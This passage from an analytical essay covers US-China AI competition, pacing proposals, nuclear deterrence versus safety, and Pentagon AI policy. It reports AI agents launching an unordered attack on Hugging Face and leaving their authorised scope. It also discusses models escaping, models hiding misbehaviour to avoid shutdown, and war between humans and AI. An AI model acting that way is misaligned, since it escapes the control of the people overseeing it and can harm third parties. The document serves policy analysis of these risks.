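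Programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a developer uses Claude to write software, many of its actions, such as editing files and running tests, happen on the developer's own computer. A Chinese lab can train on the code and the sequence of actions without seeing any reasoning, then run the code to check that it works. Chinese labs appear to have copied most in programming and to be closest to the Americans there. Programming may also matter most for safety, because AI research is mostly software work and a cyberattack is mostly code. The average gap could therefore overstate the American lead where safety is concerned.

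The defences seem to be slowing some Chinese companies. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but had not done so (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design.

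Moonshot has more to fear from losing computing power than from being blocked from distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires certain overseas data centres to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Moonshot usually has about six months between major releases, and it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas access. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation mainly hurts the later stages of training and so delays updates to existing models, while losing computing power hurts pretraining and so delays the next generation.

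DeepSeek has made important discoveries about efficiency, but these may not be enough for Chinese labs to manage without American help. ChinaTalk cites an argument from Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason for labs with less computing power to find such improvements faster, since labs with more of it can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to America.

Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but can't easily put it ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes a meeting at which Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and that it would be hard to overtake anyone that way. (Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.) If Zhang is right, a slower American frontier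 would also slow the companies that depend on copying it. But Chinese labs imitate partly because it is quick. With less to imitate, they might do more original research, in which case their past behaviour would be a poor guide to how they would act during an American slowdown.

### Limits on computing power and automated research

Amodei's warning about slowing down by more than the US lead assumes that Chinese labs maintain their current pace. ChinaTalk examines this assumption in two scenarios. In the first, the United States limits inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research.

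IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of cutting computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table applies this rate to smaller advantages, assuming the cut has had time to take full effect. Nobody knows how much distillation would recover in the new situation, so the last two columns show two possibilities.

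| American computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

A leader that gave up half of its computing power would still be about three to five months ahead. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Giving up three quarters would be much riskier.

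Controls on China would lengthen the American lead. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that rented foreign computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. By the same arithmetic, if China lost the rented part, the American lead before distillation would grow by a little over a month, and if it lost both, by nearly three. Even the larger gain would offset only part of the lead America would lose by halving its own computing power. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia's best chips, so the controls would affect them later than Moonshot or Zhipu.

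The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that having ten times as much computing power puts America one to two years ahead. It argues that safety rules in general have such a small effect by comparison that they might even help. That is plausible for testing and reporting requirements, but not for a rule that made companies give up most of their computing power.

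A limit on automated research is harder to assess, because nobody knows how much faster such research would make American labs. If the limit halved their speed, and half of China's monthly progress depended on following American work, China would slow to three quarters of its former speed. A seven-month lead would then last 28 months, instead of the 14 it would last if China kept its speed. The share of Chinese progress that depends on American work is invented here, and IFP doesn't provide a real figure. IFP estimates how far behind China would be if it hadn't distilled American models. Chinese labs would keep what they have already learned, so that estimate doesn't show how fast they would move from now on with less to copy.

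### Holding models back from the public

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American labs keep building new models at full speed but wait longer to release them. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capability keeps growing, but it thinks American regulation is heading this way.

Suppose Chinese labs match each American model seven months after its release, and American labs keep new models internal for two months before releasing them. The true gap is then nine months. If American labs wait six months longer, Chinese labs learn from each public model six months later, so the true gap grows to 15 months. The gap between the models customers can use stays at seven months.

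In practice, the American lead in the market would probably shrink, because Chinese labs can also make progress by themselves. If their own work kept them 13 months behind the best internal American models, the gap in the laboratory would stop growing at 13 months. American customers would by then be using models that were eight months old, only five months ahead of the Chinese ones.

American companies would lose some revenue under either scenario, but ChinaTalk argues that the money wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs. Theft is a worse problem for this strategy, because a spy can steal an unreleased model, and a longer wait gives the spy more time. Holding models back would also deprive Chinese labs of much less than these figures suggest if American defences against distillation already work as well as Anthropic claims. The developer would still risk losing control of its own model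 during internal use.

### How large a lead is enough

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". ChinaTalk starts from nearly the same estimate but concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China. They disagree partly about how much of the lead a month's delay would use up, and partly about how much lead the country needs to keep.

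Suppose the lead over Chinese labs is seven months and the government wants to keep at least three, so it can lose four. If every month of waiting shortens the lead by a month, the government can wait four months. If Chinese labs slow down as well and each month of waiting shortens the lead by only half a month, it can wait eight. If the government refuses to let the lead shrink at all, it can wait only if waiting doesn't shorten the lead.

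Qian thinks many people in Washington are close to that last position. When she asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from their policies that they wanted the largest lead possible. She thinks the difficulty is mostly psychological. Benchmarks have shown China behind all along, but people keep finding other reasons to think it is about to win.

She goes through six of these reasons, some of which concern what goes into AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese labs lack. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and progress now depends more on specialised data for the later stages of training, which counts against China's supposed advantage in data. Prominent researchers have returned from America, but of 100 researchers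 of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. The other reasons concern the use of AI, such as the popularity of China's open-weight models.

Qian's answers are convincing for a pause of a few months, because talent and power stations change little in that time, but less so for a slowdown of many years. Her figure for researchers, for example, covers people who had already moved to America, while 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top graduates are staying in China to work.

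Besides fear, uncertainty about the size of the lead is a reason to want a margin. Estimates of the gap run from three to nine months, and China may be closest in programming, so a cautious government could reasonably allow for error. But it should say how large a margin it wants and what evidence would persuade it that the lead was big enough. Otherwise it can delay safety rules indefinitely by saying it needs to get further ahead first.

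The lead a country needs also depends on what the lead is for. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why industry, energy and alliances would no longer matter. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy that depends on those other strengths, in which China accepts models one to two years behind America's but puts them into factories, drones and missile targeting sooner. A country that fears this strategy would gain little from extending its lead in AI models by a few months.

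### Chip controls and the rivalry with China

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists measures he supports, including limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. In his November essay he backed three bills, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. In a separate paper about 2028, Anthropic argues that such policies could give democracies a "commanding lead" and avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race.

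The 2013 model of a race between AI teams gives some support to lengthening the lead, since a leader who is further ahead can be safer. But the measures that lengthen the lead also give China reasons to compete harder. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a self-sufficient chip industry. They have in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to make Chinese firms buy domestic ones. This leaves Chinese labs with fewer good chips in the short run, but could leave America with less control over China's progress in the long run.

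How soon that could happen is uncertain. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. According to Astral Codex Ten, China itself estimates that it will take ten years to catch up in chip production. The controls therefore look more useful for a slowdown in the next year or two than for one that lasts into the 2030s.

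They may also make Amodei's third step harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". mtslive's *America First* reports that Chinese leaders had already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI. The newspaper has an obvious interest in opposing chip controls, but its reading isn't absurd, because Amodei does want to keep China behind. Despite this suspicion, Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue with Washington later in September.

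Amodei could answer that China has little reason to bargain with a country it is about to overtake. But the largest possible lead may not be the best one for reaching an agreement, because the kind of pact Stafford and Trager describe can fail when the gap is too wide.

### Who wants to slow down

Many of the people who build frontier AI say they want the option of slowing down. Fist and Khan of IFP report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier company signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories ask the government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to slow automated AI development, but signing doesn't commit anyone to slowing down now. Fist and Khan agree that the government should prepare, and they favour policies that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

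OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages supporting the letter. Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that when Amodei's essay appeared, Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Alberto adds that Hassabis also expressed support. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The promises about evaluators are the easiest of these statements to check, but they don't slow anyone down.

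President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). He also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*. At the end of September he nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures might catch a careless company, but no court can enforce them, and each company can still decide how fast it goes.

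Some critics object to letting the companies set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. Amodei has since said that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects instead to Amodei's turn to legislation. He worries about who would control the officials with the power to stop AI development, and he thinks that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition.

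Others want to go much further than pacing. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Thezvi replies that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every country. Such a pause would remove that objection, so if he still refused, China would not be his main reason.

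American law could change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House is likely to be unenthusiastic.

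## How deterrence differs from safety

A large lead in AI appeals to governments partly for military reasons. Stronger forces make it easier for a country to deter its adversaries, which means keeping them from acting by convincing them that they would fail or lose more than they gained. But a lead doesn't stop a country's own systems from failing, and some measures that frighten an adversary also make accidents more likely.

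### Punishment and denial

A state can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to hurt the attacker afterwards, as when a nuclear power threatens to destroy the cities of anyone who destroys its own. Deterrence by denial is a defence good enough that the attack would probably fail. Against a cyberattack, the threat of sanctions would be deterrence by punishment, while well-patched software and good backups would be deterrence by denial.

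Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial both depend on capability, credibility and communication. The state must be able to do what it threatens, the adversary must believe that it would, and the adversary must know which action would bring the response. Threats of punishment are harder to make credible, because retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack and may hurt the retaliator too. Denial is easier to make credible, because few people doubt that a country under attack will use its defences.

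Suppose an attacker would gain 100 from a successful attack, has a 50% chance of success, and would lose 1,000 if the target retaliated. The attack looks worthwhile only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 5%. Severe punishment can therefore deter an attacker who doubts that it will come. If better defences cut the chance of success to 10%, a chance of retaliation just above 1% would be enough to deter the attack.

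This calculation leaves out what the adversary expects to happen if it does nothing. Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger United States in 1941 because the alternatives looked even worse to them. Threats can also provoke an attack by worsening the security dilemma, the danger scholars describe in the spiral model.

### Two different aims

Safety means keeping unintended harm improbable, whether or not there is an adversary. Engineers can sometimes state this aim as a number. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* discusses a 1957 report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on what probability of an accidental nuclear explosion would be acceptable. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep that probability below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million if the weapon is in an accident such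 as a fire or crash.

| | Deterrence | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour has to change | An adversary's | That of the system and the people who build and run it |
| What counts as success | The adversary decides not to act | Accidents stay rare and limited |
| Secrecy | Protects weapons, but a secret threat deters nobody | Keeps designs from thieves, but hides faults from people who could fix them |
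| Readiness | Usually makes the threat more believable | Usually gives accidents more chances to happen |
| Risk | Sometimes useful for putting pressure on an adversary | Something to reduce |

The Soviet Union's "dead hand" shows how secrecy can defeat deterrence. This partly automatic system could launch Soviet missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders, but Moscow kept it secret, so it could have done little to deter the United States. Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, later said its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait before responding to an uncertain warning. Rendall and colleagues see it as a precedent for automating nuclear decisions with AI, which they think might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

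Keeping weapons ready can also conflict with safety. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that more than 2,000 nuclear weapons are on alert because governments believe weapons must be ready to be effective, and it expects mishaps to continue. The Pentagon's AI strategy puts a high value on speed, which involves a similar trade-off.

Still, the aims overlap more than the table suggests. *On Deterrence* (Seaton, Gardner and Porter, 1980), a collection by military officers, discusses principles that include controllability and not provoking the adversary, as well as preparedness and credibility. A government that can't control its forces can't credibly promise to hold back if the adversary does.

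### Danger as a way to apply pressure

Deterrence and safety conflict most sharply when a government creates danger on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling called one way of doing this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

A nuclear power can't easily threaten all-out war over a small dispute, because the war would destroy it too. But it can do something that might lead to war without anyone choosing war, such as sending warships to confront an adversary's fleet. Once the ships are close together, a nervous captain might open fire against orders. The adversary can end the danger by giving way. Schelling later compared this to two mountaineers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where he might slip.

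Suppose a dispute is worth 10 to one side and 20 to the other, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. The first side should give way once the chance of war passes about 1%, and the second once it passes about 2%. The second can win by raising the risk to somewhere between those levels. In a real crisis each side has to guess how much the other cares, so both may hold out for a while, hoping the other will give way. If ten crises each carried a 1% risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be nearly 10%.

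A safety engineer would want to remove that 1%, but that would also remove the threat, because the adversary could ignore warships that were certain never to fire by mistake.

Risk puts pressure on an adversary only if the adversary notices it and can end it by giving way. A hidden fault in a missile adds danger without adding pressure. The same is true of a misaligned AI system that would cause harm whatever the adversary did. A government could make its threats more credible by handing part of a military response to an AI system it couldn't fully predict. But it would also need to be able to take back control once the adversary gave way, and an unpredictable system is poorly suited to that.

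A 2026 essay in War Room, a US Army War College publication, recommends Schelling's idea for deterring China, on the grounds that people have begun to doubt American threats. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, could also depend on fear of where a crisis might lead.

### Always and never

Armed forces with nuclear weapons have to pursue deterrence and safety together. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described this as the always/never problem. The weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use and never explode or launch otherwise. A government that worries mostly about a surprise attack wants its weapons assembled, spread out and in the hands of officers who could fire them if the capital were destroyed. One that worries about accidents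 or disobedient officers wants them locked up.

Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. They are a good compromise because they make unauthorised use much harder and barely delay anyone who has the code. But a crew that never receives the code can't retaliate. The US Navy worried about this, and its missile submarines had no comparable outside control until the late 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force once set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid any delay, but the Air Force denies it.

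In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. It was on airborne alert, a practice meant to strengthen deterrence by keeping bombers with live weapons in the air, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy every bomber on the ground. Both bombs fell from the plane. One went through most of the steps towards detonation, much as it would have in an attack, but its arming switch was still in the safe position. In 1969 Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, concluded that this one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

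The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, has released detailed Sandia reports on Goldsboro from the month after the crash. It has also released one on a December 1964 accident at a Minuteman site in South Dakota, where a maintenance error fired a small rocket, which knocked the warhead to the bottom of the silo.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, used the American nuclear forces to compare two theories of accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to high reliability theory, organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems where a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Nuclear forces seemed unlikely to fit Perrow's theory, since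 the military had every reason to be careful, but Sagan concluded that it explained their history better.

One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made it sound like an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his car's lights.

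The military had installed the alarm to protect its forces. Sagan argued that safeguards and backups add complexity, so they can cause accidents as well as prevent them. He also found that people in these organisations had reasons to play down their near misses, which made it harder to learn from them.

However, Rowan (2015) points out in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite many close calls. This counts in favour of the designers, particularly since the last safeguard held at Goldsboro. But if the chance of an accidental detonation were 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has already led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever, and they worry that early success in aligning AI could make people similarly complacent.

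### False alarms

A country that plans to retaliate before enemy missiles arrive needs to know they are coming. Suppose attacks occur on 1 day in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of them but also gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system would almost certainly detect the one expected attack, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, even though it is very accurate on any given day.

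On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. He reported a false alarm, and ground radar later showed no missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Checking a second system, as Soviet officers did with the radar, helps most when the two systems make unrelated mistakes. If two independent systems have the error rates above, an alarm from both on the same day is real about 91% of the time. But both would detect only 98% of attacks, so a government that waited for both would miss twice as many attacks as one that relied on a single system. The benefit also shrinks quickly if the systems can fail for the same reason. If one false alarm in ten affects both, a double alarm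 is real only about 9% of the time. Adding a second lock involves a similar trade-off, because it makes misuse less likely but can also jam.

How a government judges an alarm depends as much on its beliefs about its adversary as on its sensors. If tension rises until the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original single system is real about half the time. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad. Deliberately raising tension, as Schelling's threat requires, gives officers more reason to believe the next false alarm.

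The right response also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let π be the chance that an alarm is real, G the loss that acting at once would prevent if the alarm is real, and F the harm that acting would cause if the alarm is false. Acting makes sense if πG is greater than (1 − π)F. If π is 1%, G must be more than 99 times F. Launching nuclear missiles is very unlikely to meet that condition, since a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war.

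An AI company that monitors its own models can act on alarms much more readily, as OpenAI does under its 30-minute rule. Pausing may be worthwhile even if 99 alarms in 100 are false, because a mistaken pause wastes some time and computing power, while ignoring a real alarm could let a model escape.

### Forces that can wait

Deterrence and safety are more compatible when a government has less to lose by waiting. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can wait to see whether a warning is real and still retaliate if it is. These submarines make G in the formula much smaller.

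In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence was far from automatic. American weapons would have to survive a surprise attack, receive their orders and get past Soviet defences, so the number that existed before a war was a poor guide to how many would reach their targets. The article's introduction in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a popular contrary theory, that Soviet superiority wouldn't matter as long as the United States could devastate Soviet cities.

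Vulnerable weapons are also dangerous because each side may attack out of fear that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into war this way, with each one's fear of the other's fear increasing a small initial chance of attack. Forces that can survive an attack make striking first less useful and waiting less dangerous. In a 1960 magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that such forces help against accidental attacks and false alarms as well as deliberate attacks.

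A procedure can serve both deterrence and safety. Wohlstetter's group at RAND proposed that bombers take off on warning but turn back at a set point unless they receive an order to continue. The bombers would escape an attack on their bases, and if the alarm was false or a radio failed, they would return without attacking.

Some ways of protecting weapons are much less safe than others. Airborne alert protected bombers from being destroyed on the ground, but it also led to crashes with hydrogen bombs on board at Goldsboro, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. The United States ended the flights after the Thule crash. By then it had submarines and well-protected missiles, so it lost little deterrence.

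Adversaries can also help each other avoid accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately if an accident created a risk of nuclear war.

### Deterring attacks and preventing accidents

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, extended this reasoning to AI in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). The United States seeks better technology than its adversaries partly to deter them. But deterrence, he writes, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". He expects accidents and unplanned interactions because new military technologies are complex and hard to understand. He also expects other countries to copy them soon, often with lower safety standards and less money for precautions. Danzig therefore thinks the pursuit of superiority will increase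 the risk of losing control.

Danzig doesn't call for America to give up its superiority, and he admits that nobody can reliably estimate the added risk. Someone who thinks war is likely could accept everything he says and still prefer to stay ahead. But he does show that superiority's value for deterrence isn't evidence of safety. Governments have to work on safety separately, and he wants them to start at the design stage, because adding controls after people depend on a technology is very expensive and may be impossible.

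Armed forces often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves important decisions. Danzig thinks this helps little and will help less over time. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) illustrates the problem with an Air France crash in which the autopilot switched off and the pilot didn't know what to do. Many military operators are newly trained 18-year-olds, or officers who change jobs too often to become experts. Petrov is a good counterexample, but he was an engineer who knew the warning system well and had a few minutes to think. An officer supervising thousands of AI agents might have neither the expertise nor the time.

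Danzig also thinks the United States must help its adversaries control their technology, because an accident with a foreign AI system could harm Americans too. He suggests agreed ways to report accidents, shared controls and joint plans for emergencies. This can seem strange to people who think mainly about deterrence, since an adversary with safer technology may also be more effective. For example, a coded lock might let a rival spread its weapons more widely without losing control of them. The case for sharing is strongest for methods that prevent accidents without making a system much more powerful.

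A government can threaten retaliation to deter a rival from using AI to attack its power grid, but it can't deter a defect in the grid's own software, because a defect doesn't make choices that a threat could change. Similarly, the threat of a fine can deter a company from skipping a test but won't repair a flawed model the company has already built.

Deterrence by denial carries over to safety better than deterrence by punishment. Isolated computers, patched software and good backups limit the damage from a foreign hacker, a misaligned model or an ordinary mistake. Unlike retaliation, they work even when nobody knows who caused the damage.

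AI agents pose a serious difficulty because they can launch attacks that nobody at their company ordered, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face in 2026. If agents broke into a foreign military network, that country's government would have to guess whether someone had sent them. It might retaliate for an accident, or excuse a deliberate attack as an accident. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already weakened its forces. They add that nobody can count AI the way people count planes and missiles, so both sides might expect to win.

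Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) often compared AI with nuclear weapons, but stressed that the two differ fundamentally and that AI needs new ways to manage risk. One difference is that a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy for decades without leaving its silo. An AI system is useful only when it runs, and because people use AI every day, it has many more chances to go wrong.

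### Whether people could deter AI agents

Unlike defects, some AI agents might respond to threats. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers systems that are about as powerful as humans, have goals that conflict with people's, and can reason about what others will do. He analyses these systems using the bargaining model of war, in which two sides want the same resources and fighting destroys some of them.

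If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the total, to each side. Both would do better under any division that gives each more than 40%. Peace is always possible in this simple case, however much the two sides' goals conflict.

Deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of victory, each will demand at least 56% of what is at stake, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein considers such disagreement especially likely between people and AI because tests of AI capabilities are a poor guide to how a war would go, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that AI agents could be serious opponents.

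People and AI agents might also be unable to trust a bargain. AI agents that kept getting more capable could demand better terms later, so people might prefer to fight while they could still win. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance of power, since accepting an off switch makes an AI system weaker and being allowed to improve itself makes it stronger. Rendall and colleagues also think both sides might have reasons to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

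Once fighting began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. Human enemies have often held back because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack. An AI system may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

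Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose by fighting. More speculatively, he suggests giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy in retaliation for an attack on that city.

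Better measurement and limits on growth are useful for other reasons, so people can support them without accepting the rest of his argument. Punishment is harder, because people would have to know what an AI system values before they could threaten to take it away. Developers who understood a system that well might be able to correct its goals instead. Threatening to shut a system down could also teach it to hide its misbehaviour, since it would have more to lose from being caught.

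A reader of the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that people can't negotiate with a hurricane, and that ants wouldn't survive by learning to bargain with humans. The paper excludes AI systems far more powerful than people for the same reason, since they would lose too little in a war to have any incentive to compromise. Its argument could still apply to weaker systems, but perhaps not for long if they quickly learned to improve themselves.

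## Speed as policy in the US armed forces

In January 2026 the US armed forces adopted a policy on AI that comes close to decisive action. They already used AI to choose targets, process surveillance and write reports, and their leaders wanted to expand its use greatly and quickly. In a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to build an "AI-first" force. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and asked them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

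### Who has to justify a delay

Hegseth wants the Pentagon to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. His list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification, contracting, hiring and security approvals. An official who refuses to share data with the office in charge of the strategy has seven days to justify the refusal.

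The power to waive non-statutory rules covers most of the Pentagon's AI safety rules, because Congress has written few laws about military AI. For example, the directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, is department policy that a secretary can change without asking Congress.

Seven "pace-setting projects" were supposed to show what the new approach could do.

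| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Combat | Develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Improve simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
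| Project Grant | Intelligence | Make deterrence more active, with pressure whose results can be interpreted |
| GenAI.mil | Office and general use | Give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models |
| Enterprise Agents | Office and general use | Work out how to build AI agents for administrative work quickly and securely |

Hegseth put all seven projects under the same pressure, even though a mistake by Agent Network could kill people and a mistake in a draft written with GenAI.mil wastes a few hours of work. Each project has to report monthly on how fast it deploys, and the Pentagon ranks later projects by speed and impact. Hegseth asked for measures of how much people use AI and how much it helps their missions, but he didn't ask for a measure of accidents.

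The 30-day target is hard to combine with thorough testing. Suppose a company releases a new version of its model every 60 days and a full evaluation takes 90 days. A force that meets the target receives each version 30 days after release and replaces it at 90 days, just as the evaluation ends, so it never uses a fully evaluated model. A force that waits for the results uses models that are 90 to 150 days old instead of 30 to 90. In this example, not waiting gains two months of AI progress, and whether that is worth the risk depends on what the model is for.

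### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth used the word "alignment" once in the memo and didn't define it. If he meant it as AI safety researchers do, he was accepting the risk that a system may pursue unintended aims. The size of that risk depends heavily on the system. A chatbot that sometimes misreads a request is tolerable, but an agent that leaves its authorised scope, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, would be far more dangerous inside a network that helps to carry out strikes.

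Other parts of the memo suggest a second meaning. Hegseth objects to models with "ideological 'tuning'" and to company policies that might limit lawful military uses. The fault there is that a model follows its maker's values and refuses an officer's request. Training a model to refuse less would fix that problem but not the first one. A model that accepts every order can still identify the wrong building or carry out an order in a way nobody wanted.

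Hegseth asserts that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, but he estimates neither risk. He may be right about the tools most of his staff use today. But the strategy has no capability threshold above which this judgement stops applying, so commanders would also have to accept imperfect alignment in a much more powerful agent.

### The Pentagon's reasons for hurrying

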